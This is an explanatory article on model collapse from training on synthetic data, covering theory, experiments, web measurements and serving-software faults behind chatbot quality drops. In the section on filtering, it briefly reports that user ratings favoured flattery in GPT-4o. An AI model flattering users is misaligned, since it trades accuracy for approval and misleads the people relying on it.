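Linear regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of d inputs, shows the difference exactly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, the first model learns from T real examples whose answers contain random noise with variance σ². It then relabels the same examples, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from the new labels.

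Noise in one batch of labels shifts the fitted weights by some random error e. On average, that error adds this much to the squared test error:

V = σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, V is 0.1.

Under replacement, model n inherits the weights of model n − 1 and adds its own error:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ

The errors are independent, so their average squares add up. The test error after n generations is n × V, which grows forever.

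Under accumulation, model n learns from n equal batches, so its weights are the average of what each batch alone would give. The first n − 1 batches average to wₙ₋₁, because they were the previous model's training data. The newest batch gives wₙ₋₁ + eₙ. Therefore:

wₙ = [(n − 1) × wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ / n

Dividing an error by n divides its square by n², so the test error is:

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

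This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. However many generations follow, the error stays within 64% of the first model's.

A larger dataset alone doesn't have this effect. If developers replace the data each generation but make each synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been, generation n adds V/n, and the total still grows without limit, though slowly.

| Regime | Error after 10 generations | After 100 generations |
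|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 V | 100 V |
| Replace, with growing synthetic datasets | 2.9 V | 5.2 V |
| Accumulate | 1.55 V | 1.63 V |

When each generation's synthetic data replaces the previous generation's, the error can still be bounded if the datasets grow fast enough. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that this requires dataset size to grow faster than in proportion to the generation number, and faster still if the fitting method is biased. When the task is to estimate the mean of a bell curve, doubling the dataset every generation keeps the error below twice its starting value. After 20 doublings, though, the dataset is about a million times its original size.

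### Experiments with small models

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also tested the idea on neural networks in 2024. The researchers pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new collection of the same size. Under replacement, the loss on real test stories rose with each generation. Under accumulation, it stayed level or fell. ("Real" is relative here, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories.)

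Accumulation also gave the later models more data and more training steps. To check whether this explained the benefit, the researchers trained other models on purely synthetic datasets that grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, but more slowly, as the regression result predicts.

The results for other kinds of data were more mixed. Under replacement, a diffusion model of molecules got much worse in its first synthetic generation and then hardly changed, while under accumulation its loss stayed roughly constant. An image model trained on celebrity faces eventually generated only one face under replacement. Under accumulation, its faces varied in major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses, and its error still rose slowly.

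Joshua Kazdan and colleagues added the fixed-budget case in a 2025 ICML paper, using simple statistical models and fine-tuned language models. Replacement again led to collapse, and accumulation kept the loss stable. With a fixed budget, the loss worsened gradually instead of exploding.

### Whether a little synthetic data stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They mix real examples with synthetic ones from a source whose answers follow a slightly wrong rule. When the examples far outnumber the inputs, the test error is approximately:

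σ² × d / n + p² × c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how wrong the synthetic source is. More data shrinks only the first term. With 100 inputs and both σ² and c² equal to 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Total examples | All real | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
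| 100 million | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

A 1% synthetic share makes almost no difference with 10,000 examples, but with 100 million it makes the error about a hundred times higher, and collecting more of the same mixture barely helps. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. Their paper gives 1% as an example and Ott cites 0.1%, but neither is a threshold, because any fixed share keeps the error above some minimum and a smaller share only lowers that minimum. Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem either, because with plenty of real data the best weight is close to zero.

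In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the gains from extra data slowed and then stopped. The evidence for language models is weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and a similar model's imitations of them. Synthetic text slowed the gains from extra data, but the researchers did not observe the plateau they expect.

The two regression results use different standards for collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* examines whether the error keeps growing over many generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* examines whether it keeps falling as the dataset grows. An error that stays at a fixed level therefore counts as collapse only under the second standard.

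### Eight definitions of collapse

This kind of misunderstanding is common. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, went through 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse":

1. a catastrophic rise in error on real data
2. any rise in error compared with training on real data alone
3. an error that grows without limit over the generations
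4. variety that shrinks toward zero
5. a change in how much additional data helps
6. whole clusters of the real data vanishing or blurring together
7. rare cases vanishing
8. output unlike anything in the real data

The experiment in which Alemohammad and colleagues kept all the real face photos counts as collapse under the second definition but not the third. The generator's distance from the real photos, measured with a standard score called FID, doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the images had become worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* concluded from the same curve that the model had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

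Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, especially that all earlier data is deleted after each generation. They say leading developers train on growing datasets that mix real and synthetic data, and work to improve the data's quality. They still take the loss of rare cases seriously. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so it isn't an independent verdict on the dispute. Its point about the definitions holds regardless of who is right.

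### How far the guarantees extend

Linear regression is very different from a language model, so theorists have looked for more general conditions. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the weights that make the training data most probable. Pretraining a language model to minimize −ln(p) approximates this. They prove that with accumulation, later models stay close to the truth, and their error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for n samples per generation. The required n grows very slowly with the number of generations, so the guarantee holds even when real data is a tiny share of the total.

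The proof requires that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its weights, that the set of possible outputs not depend on the weights, and that the data be informative about every weight. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately, but their examples cover only the first two.

They also construct cases where accumulation fails. In one, the first model is an excellent fit, but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though half of its training data is real. In another, collapse always happens eventually, and the case can be built so that larger samples delay it arbitrarily little. The researchers designed these cases to be difficult, so they are weak evidence about ordinary models. But they disprove the claim that keeping the original data is always enough to prevent collapse.

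### One real data point per generation

For some simple models, a tiny amount of real data prevents collapse even without accumulation. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, which are standard distributions such as the bell curve and the coin flip. In several of their examples, adding one real data point to each generation keeps these models from losing nearly all their variety.

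For example, suppose a model of a coin flip gives heads a probability of 100%. It generates 999 heads, and a new model trained only on those flips could never produce tails. If the developer adds one real flip that lands tails, the new model gives tails a probability of 0.1%, and tails can become more common again.

A single real flip still matters among millions of generated ones, because more generated flips also reduce the random drift that the real flip counteracts. The pull of the real flip and the variance of the drift are both inversely proportional to the number of generated flips, so the balance between them stays the same.

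Preventing collapse in this sense doesn't make the model accurate. In Jangjoo and colleagues' formula, the long-run spread of the model's estimates depends on the number of real points per generation but not on the number of generated ones. With one real flip per generation, the model's estimate of the coin's bias keeps varying widely.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to language models. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that their proof relies on classical statistics, which assumes far fewer weights than large neural networks have. A model of a coin also has only two outcomes to learn, whereas a language model may have forgotten thousands of rare facts, and one real sentence can restore only the few that it mentions.

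### Fresh data that nobody can tell apart

New web text contains both human and generated writing, usually without labels. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, worked out when a model can still learn the truth from such a mixture. Their model is a bell curve in any number of dimensions. All data accumulates, and each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model. The estimates approach the truth if, and only if, this sum grows without limit:

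Σ (real share of batch t) × (batch t's share of all data so far)

If all batches are the same size, batch t makes up about 1/t of the data accumulated so far. If 1% of every batch is real, the real data in batch t is about 0.01/t of that total. Over all batches, these fractions add up to roughly 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit, so the model's error shrinks toward zero. The real share of each batch can even fall toward zero, provided it falls slowly. A share of 1/ln(t) is enough, but with 1/√t the error levels off above zero.

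However, the improvement can be extremely slow. The table shows how much the dataset must grow to halve the squared error of the estimated mean, once training has gone on for a long time.

| Synthetic share of each batch | Growth needed |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |
| 100% | The error never halves |

When the synthetic share is below 50%, synthetic data makes the error larger but doesn't slow its decline. At 99%, the guarantee has no practical value. The error can also rise before it falls. It first rose by 25% in the researchers' example with a 90% synthetic share.

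This optimistic result is compatible with strong model collapse because the synthetic data comes from a different kind of source in each case. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, the current model generates it, and that model improves as real data arrives. In the formula from Dohmatob and colleagues, the synthetic source stays equally wrong no matter how much data the developer collects. The web contains both kinds of synthetic data, since output from old models stays online after better ones replace them.

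Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models repeatedly on small photos. Whenever new batches included some real photos, later models were better than the first. Without real photos, the models never improved, but their error stayed bounded. When the share of synthetic photos was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect their simple training setup was the cause.

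*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on fresh data. Each generation's bias did the most damage when fresh data was scarce, and this bias grew when the models stopped removing noise from their images too early. When later generations stopped progressively closer to the end of denoising, their output moved back toward the real distribution.

Guarantees about bell curves don't cover much of what people fear losing, because a bell curve is fully described by its mean and spread and has no separate rare facts to lose. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) points out that bell-curve approximations miss what happens when a rare case appears only a few times. It adds that long-run criteria describe endless generations, while real developers train a limited number of models with limited real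 data.

### Models that train on one another

Web text comes from many different models, so a developer's next model will learn from the output of competitors' models as well as the developer's own. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents such a system as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. A stable source is one that never changes, such as a source of real data or a model that nobody retrains. A retrained model is unstable if no path of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Wu and colleagues prove that a model collapses if and only if it is unstable or an unstable model's output reaches it, directly or through other models.

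If companies A, B and C train their models only on one another's output, all three models collapse. If company D trains on 90% real data and 10% output from C, its model collapses too, because C's errors grow without limit and D keeps absorbing a fixed share of them. If company E trains only on the output of a model that never changes, its model doesn't collapse, even without any real data. If A begins to include real data in every round, B and C benefit through A's output, and none of the five models collapses.

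The criterion defines collapse strictly, as error that grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data. It covers linear regression and a broader class of statistical models, and assumes that each arrow always represents at least a minimum share of the training data. It doesn't give the number of rounds collapse would take, so D's model might work well for a long time.

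Learning from other models can also help. Vu, Reeves and Wenger fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on science questions and another on school math. They then retrained both for 15 generations on their original data, on text the two models had generated, or on an even mixture. The table gives each model's loss.

| Model and test | At the start | Original data only | Half generated | All generated |
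|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Science model on math | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Math model on math | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Math model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With the even mixture, each model got better at the other's subject and hardly worse at its own. The generated text passed on information from training data that only one model had seen. But the models also became more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, the similarity of their answers to science prompts rose from 0.73 to 0.88 with the mixture and fell to 0.70 with original data only. Vu and colleagues warn that this homogenization could spread the same biases through much AI-generated text.

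Splitting training text among several models can also slow collapse. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models. After each round, they pooled the models' output, shuffled it and divided it among them again. A single model did best at first because it trained on all the text, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over ten rounds, four models did best.

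Using several models helped more when Hodel and West used larger models, and it still helped when they mixed in 10% real text. However, their main tests, like the Nature experiment, used beam search, which probably sped up the single model's collapse. The models also differed only in which part of the text they were trained on, so competing commercial models trained on much the same web pages may offer less protection.

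### Filtering and checking generated data

Developers can try to detect and remove all synthetic data. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulations, perfect detection helped most when 90 to 95% of new data was synthetic. With a million samples, the filtered data was equivalent to about a thousand times as many real samples as the unfiltered data. No detector is close to perfect, though, and Turgeman and Tirer describe reliable detection as an open problem.

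Another approach is to keep synthetic data but check whether it is correct. Barzilai and Shamir cite several papers in which even minimal feedback from the truth greatly reduced the risk of collapse. Suppose a model solves 60% of math problems correctly, and a program passes 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Filtering changes the odds of a correct answer as follows:

new odds = old odds × (pass rate of correct answers / pass rate of wrong answers)

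The old odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by 95/5 gives 28.5, so about 97% of the remaining answers are correct. Discarding the same number of answers at random would have left 60% correct. The improvement comes from the checker. Its verdicts depend on mathematics rather than on the model's own output, so each one adds outside information to the loop even though nobody has written new text.

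A checker can only select from the answers it receives. If the model has stopped using a rare method of solving a problem, a checker can't bring that method back, but real data or a different model might.

The same formula shows how a biased checker can do harm. Suppose half of the correct solutions use algebra and half use geometry, and the checker passes every algebraic solution but only half of the geometric ones. If each new model reproduces its filtered training data exactly, the ratio of algebraic to geometric solutions doubles every generation. Algebra's share rises from 50% to 67% after one generation, 89% after three and 97% after five. Every solution in the training data is still correct, so an accuracy test would not reveal the loss of geometric solutions.

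Some checkers pass a particular mistake more often than they pass correct answers, much as users' thumbs-up ratings favored flattery in GPT-4o. Suppose 10% of answers contain a convincing error that always passes, while correct answers pass 90% of the time. The error's share grows to 24% after ten generations and 48% after twenty. Generating more data doesn't help, because the checker applies the same bias to all of it. Developers can catch the problem by verifying a sample of the checker's verdicts in some other way.

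## Whether model collapse is happening outside the laboratory

For model collapse to be under way in commercial models, generated text would have to be common, enter training sets without effective filtering, and replace human text instead of adding to it. Newer models would also have to know fewer rare facts or produce less varied output as a result.

Generated text is common, and developers train on a lot of it, much of it deliberately. But nobody has shown that it is displacing human text, and newer models answer questions about randomly chosen subjects better than older ones did. Some newer models give less varied answers, but the best evidence suggests that this comes from fine-tuning rather than from training on web text.

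### How much of the web is AI-written

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use for training. Their Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found that 10% of 10,000 pages collected in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the figure was 35%.

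The 10% and 35% figures differ mainly because many web pages are too old to have been written by a chatbot. If 35% of all newer pages contain AI text, newer pages would have to make up a little over a quarter of the sample for the overall figure to be 10%. That is plausible but hard to check, because Pew Research Center found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages. The 35% figure therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages, and sites that date their pages may use AI more or less than other sites.

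Detector errors matter most where AI text is rare. The detector flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT's release, presumably nearly all by mistake. An error of that size barely affects a result of 10%. But in early 2026 it also flagged only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, compared with 9% of .com pages, so many of the flagged .edu and .gov pages could be false alarms.

A second detector agreed with the first on 96% of pages, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because both classified most pages as human. The same company, Pangram, makes both detectors, so they may also get the same pages wrong. The 10% includes human writing that AI had edited, which can still bring new facts into a training set.

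Articles seem to contain more AI text than the web as a whole. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* reports that Graphite, a digital marketing agency, tested more than 55,000 web addresses and found that AI wrote about half of new articles, a share that has held steady since around January 2025. People wrote 86% of the articles that appeared in Google Search, so a crawl of the whole web may contain much more AI text than readers usually see.

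### Which feared effects the data support

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, used the Internet Archive to sample websites newly published in each month from August 2022 to May 2025. By mid-2025, AI had written or helped to write about 35% of new websites. This matches Pew's figure for dated pages, but the two results aren't fully independent because both relied on a Pangram detector.

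The researchers then surveyed US adults about six feared effects of AI text, collecting 903 responses, and tested for each effect on the websites. They calculated how a measure of each effect correlated with the amount of AI text from month to month. A correlation of 1 means the two rose and fell together perfectly, −1 means they moved in perfectly opposite directions, and 0 means no link. The p-value is the chance of a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link.

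| Feared effect | Adults who agreed | Correlation | p-value | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer distinct ideas and viewpoints | 60.9% | 0.47 | 0.004 | Yes |
| More false information | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 | No |
| Artificially cheerful writing | 72.0% | 0.56 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Fewer links to outside sources | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 | No |
| Longer text with less content | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 | No |
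| A generic, uniform style | 83.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 | No |

(The published survey shares for false information add up to 110%, so at least one of them is a misprint.)

Among people who took a side, 88% of those who rarely used AI believed in these effects, compared with 76% of regular users. The gap was wider between people with an unfavorable view of AI's effect on society (91%) and everyone else (71%).

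The two supported effects could have other causes, since many things besides AI changed on the web between 2022 and 2025. Comparing AI pages directly with other pages gives somewhat better evidence. The AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning, and their average score for positive tone was about twice as high. But the similarity could be partly because people use AI for a narrower range of subjects.

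The four negative results are also weak. Fifty fact-checkers each reviewed claims from five pages, so they covered at most 250 pages, or fewer than eight a month. The test of style counted shared three-letter sequences, a crude measure that could miss a real change. The study therefore doesn't show that the public is wrong about accuracy or style.

### Whether AI text displaces human text

The share of AI text can rise even if people write as much as before. If people publish 65 pages and AI adds 35, the AI share goes from zero to 35%. None of these studies measured how much people publish.

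Developers can also keep training on old text, such as Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008. This is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it. Recent knowledge is more vulnerable to collapse, because a model can learn about the events of 2026 only from the newer part of the web, more of which is written by AI. Dan Klein of UC Berkeley, quoted in The Star, worries that future models will have little to learn from if people stop creating knowledge independently of AI.

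### Ten trillion synthetic tokens

Developers also add generated text on purpose. *K2-Horizon* reports that the K2 Team trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, a little under half the size of the 22-trillion-token corpus shared by four of its six models. The team filtered web text for language, quality, duplicates and personal information, but not for authorship, so some unlabeled AI text probably got in too.

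For math, the team had two open models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, solve about 250 million problems. GPT-OSS then rewrote many of the solutions as study guides and dialogues. For programming, it wrote 259 million tasks, each based on a random combination of a programming concept, a piece of real code and settings such as difficulty and style.

Another set, of 3.2 trillion tokens, drew on real web pages. For each of about 6 million questions, a search tool retrieved eight documents, and GPT-OSS used them to write texts in a given form, such as a legal memorandum or a lesson plan.

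The team did not verify most of this material. It argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would reduce variety. It did filter out more damaging faults, such as unfinished answers and endless repetition.

The team's main concern was variety, because at this scale synthetic data "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns". They measured repetition by compressing large batches of documents, since repetitive text shrinks more. An early version of the pipeline, without search or random settings, produced text clearly more repetitive than natural web pages, but the final version came close to matching them. This method can detect repeated wording but not missing facts.

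Some repetition still got through. GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming tasks with "Good luck!", and the team removed the phrase. A more harmful pattern appeared in recordings of AI agents fixing code, where the project was always in a folder called /workspace. The model learned to look there, and its pass rate fell by 40% on tasks that kept the project elsewhere and didn't give its location. The team fixed this by varying the folder.

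The largest model did well overall. The table compares it, before its final training stage, with finished open models of broadly similar size.

| Test | K2-Horizon | GLM 5.1 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.7 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math (AIME 2026) | 92.5 | 90.0 | 91.8 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.5 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 89.7 | 92.8 |
| Harder knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 82.6 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 88.5 |

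After final training, the model ranked first or second on most coding and agent tests against four other open models, but was weaker on expert-level science. These results show that training heavily on synthetic text doesn't always ruin a model. They can't show whether the synthetic text reduced the model's general knowledge, because the team didn't train a matching model without it. The synthetic text also came mostly from other models that had learned from human text, so the results reflect one round of training on model output rather than many successive rounds.

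### Experiments with synthetic text in pretraining

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models in controlled comparisons, with up to 3 billion weights per model and up to 200 billion training tokens. They tested two kinds of synthetic text: rephrased text, in which a model rewrote existing web pages in clear prose or as questions and answers, and textbook-style text, in which it wrote new chapters from a few keywords.

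| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rephrased | No faster |
| One-third rephrased, two-thirds web | Reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster with larger amounts of data |
| All textbook-style | Notably higher loss |
| One-third textbook-style, two-thirds web | Lower loss after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbook-style, one-third web | Higher loss |

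In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbook-style text was often below 5% for small models and datasets and rose with scale. Text from a model with 70 billion weights was no better for training than text from one with 8 billion, and the larger model's clear-prose rewrites were consistently worse.

Rephrased text probably works better because each passage starts from a real page and keeps much of its content. A model writing a textbook chapter from keywords has to rely on what it learned in training.

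These results conflict with the prediction from *Strong Model Collapse* that any fixed share of synthetic data eventually limits progress. When Kang and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited data and model size, every mixture reached a lower loss than web text alone. But the web text was unfiltered, so rephrasing also cleaned it up. A carefully filtered corpus might benefit less. The experiments also covered only one generation, so they don't test whether errors build up over several.

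Results from small models can also be misleading. The K2 Team compared three data mixtures using models with 1.5 billion weights. The mixture with the most instruction-style data averaged 40.5 on 13 tests, while the one with the most web text averaged 36.6. Using scaling formulas, the team predicted the opposite order at 31 billion weights, with 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mixture and 57.4 for the web-heavy one, so it chose a web-heavy mixture. Kang and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect, with larger models doing slightly better on one-third rephrased text than on two-thirds.

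### Whether newer models know fewer rare facts

Rising benchmark scores are poor evidence against model collapse, because benchmarks seldom cover the facts most at risk. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) points out that leading models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, so these questions no longer distinguish the models well. Test questions can also leak into training data and inflate the scores.

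*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asks each model for all the facts it can produce about 10,000 randomly selected Wikipedia subjects, instead of using questions chosen in advance, and checks its statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. The F1 score combines the share of the model's statements that these sources support with the share of the sources' facts that the model produced. It rose unevenly from 0.135 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.443 for GPT-5.5, mainly because the newer model recalled more facts.

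Widespread collapse would produce the opposite. The result doesn't rule out a smaller loss, since better training could add more facts than contaminated data removes. The test also required each subject to have a fairly substantial Wikipedia article, which excluded the most obscure subjects.

### Whether newer models give less varied answers

Accuracy tests can also miss a loss of variety, so researchers measure it separately.

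Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models to name a tree and found that 95% of all answers were "oak". In an older study of US students, 31% gave "oak" as their first answer. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's.

This is getting worse at some companies but not at others. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave increasingly conventional answers, while several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. Parikh found no clear overall trend when comparing small models only with small ones and large models only with large ones.

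Studies of longer answers have conflicting results. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 when the models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects, but only from 0.34 to just above 0.32 on a broader set of open-ended requests.

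Such distances are hard to interpret. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) used a similar method and found high similarity among more than 70 models. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) showed that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also passed the first paper's threshold for similarity, because they answered the same prompt. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter test. The decline that Patel and colleagues found could reflect converging length or format as well as converging ideas.

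Factual variety in model output seems to have increased. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) asked 27 models to write about 155 topics, then split the answers into 70 million claims. They grouped claims with the same meaning and calculated the effective number of different claims, exp(entropy). Ten equally common claims count as 10, but the number is lower if one of them dominates. This number rose over about three years of releases in most model families. Every model still gave less varied information than the top 40 pages of a Google search, and larger models gave less variety than smaller ones.

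Newer models may write less varied language than older ones. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared news paragraphs written by models from 2023, by newer models and by *The New York Times*. The newer models used a narrower range of grammar and word types than the older ones, partly because they avoided specifics such as names and dates, while the newspaper's range hardly changed. But only the newer models had instruction tuning, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of newer web data. Vocabulary size is also inconclusive evidence. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found larger vocabularies in models from 2026 than in those from 2024, but mostly because the newer models wrote more.

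Parikh's tests give the clearest evidence about the cause. OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model with published checkpoints from each training stage, gave the most popular answer 23% of the time after pretraining and 54% after supervised fine-tuning. Later stages changed that share little. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all, and the pretrained model already tended to favor the popular answers. Two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained model also differed greatly: one gave mostly conventional answers, while the other ranked among the most unusual of all 105 models.

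This suggests that fine-tuning, rather than AI text on the web, is the main cause of the sameness. Synthetic data could still contribute, because models often write the fine-tuning examples. For instance, GPT-OSS wrote most of the answers in the K2 Team's fine-tuning conversations.

None of these studies isolates the effect of AI text on the web. Doing so would require pretraining two models of the same size with the same recipe, one on web pages from before ChatGPT and the other on recent pages, then testing their knowledge of rare facts and the variety of their output before and after fine-tuning.

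## Faults in the software around an unchanged model

A chatbot can also get worse suddenly without any change to its weights. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI both traced user complaints to the software that passes messages to the model and returns its answers.

### From a message to an answer

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test. The request goes through four steps, and each can lower the quality of the answer:

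1. The harness builds the prompt from the system prompt, the earlier conversation, the model's stored reasoning and the new message. It also sets options such as how long the model should think. If the stored reasoning is missing, the model can't see why it made its earlier edits.
2. A router sends the prompt to one of many servers. They can differ in hardware and settings, so some may give worse answers.
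3. The server's chips run the prompt through the weights and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Rounding or faulty code can distort these probabilities.
4. Sampling software discards the least likely tokens and picks one of the rest. A bug here can discard a good token.

The last two steps repeat for every token, and a single bad choice can spoil the rest of the answer.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much results differ between a chat website and an API, the direct connection that other programs use, when neither had a known fault. They sent identical prompts through both to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. Across nine benchmarks, the chat versions scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average and answered repeated questions less consistently. The gap reached 19 points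 for GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

The researchers then added publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts to the API requests. The API answers became about as inconsistent as the chat answers, but the typical accuracy gap, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't explain the gap either. The companies don't disclose which checkpoint answers each request, so the chat and API versions may have had different weights. Developers' incident reports are better evidence about causes because developers can inspect every part of their own systems.

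### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes these reports to three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Start | Main fix or rollback | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | September 4 | Sonnet 4 |
| Out-of-place tokens became likely | August 25 | September 2 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
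| The most probable token could vanish | August 25–26 | September 4–12 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

In the first, the router sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could handle a million tokens. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic sent many more requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers.

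The second fault came from a setting meant to make the servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors.

### How the most probable token disappeared

The third fault was in top-p sampling. This method ranks the tokens and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It should always keep the top token, but on Google's TPU chips it sometimes didn't.

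Anthropic first noticed this in December 2024, at a temperature of zero, a setting that should make the software always pick the most probable token. The model calculated its probabilities in bfloat16, the low-precision format that also destabilizes some training runs. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had moved some operations to 32 bits to save time, because the chip's vector processor works natively in 32 bits. As a result, operations that should have produced the same top token sometimes produced different ones.

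A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a token can be discarded this way. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.401, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.4004. One operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and sets the cutoff at 0.401. The next compares the rounded probabilities with that cutoff and discards the top token, because 0.4004 is less than 0.401.

Anthropic's engineers added a workaround. On August 26, 2025, they released a rewrite that fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method should only have made mistakes near the bottom of the list, but a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results that left out the top token.

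The effect on an answer can be large. If four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and the first disappears, the software rescales the others to 60%, 30% and 10%, so the second token comes up ten times as often as it should.

The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too. They then switched to an exact method, which was only slightly less efficient.

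### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next problems were in the harness of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes, which also affected two related products but not the API.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Deliberate or accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | March 4 – April 7 | Deliberate trade-off |
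| Deletion of earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 – April 10 | Accident in a deliberate cost-saving change |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 – April 20 | Deliberate change with an unforeseen cost |

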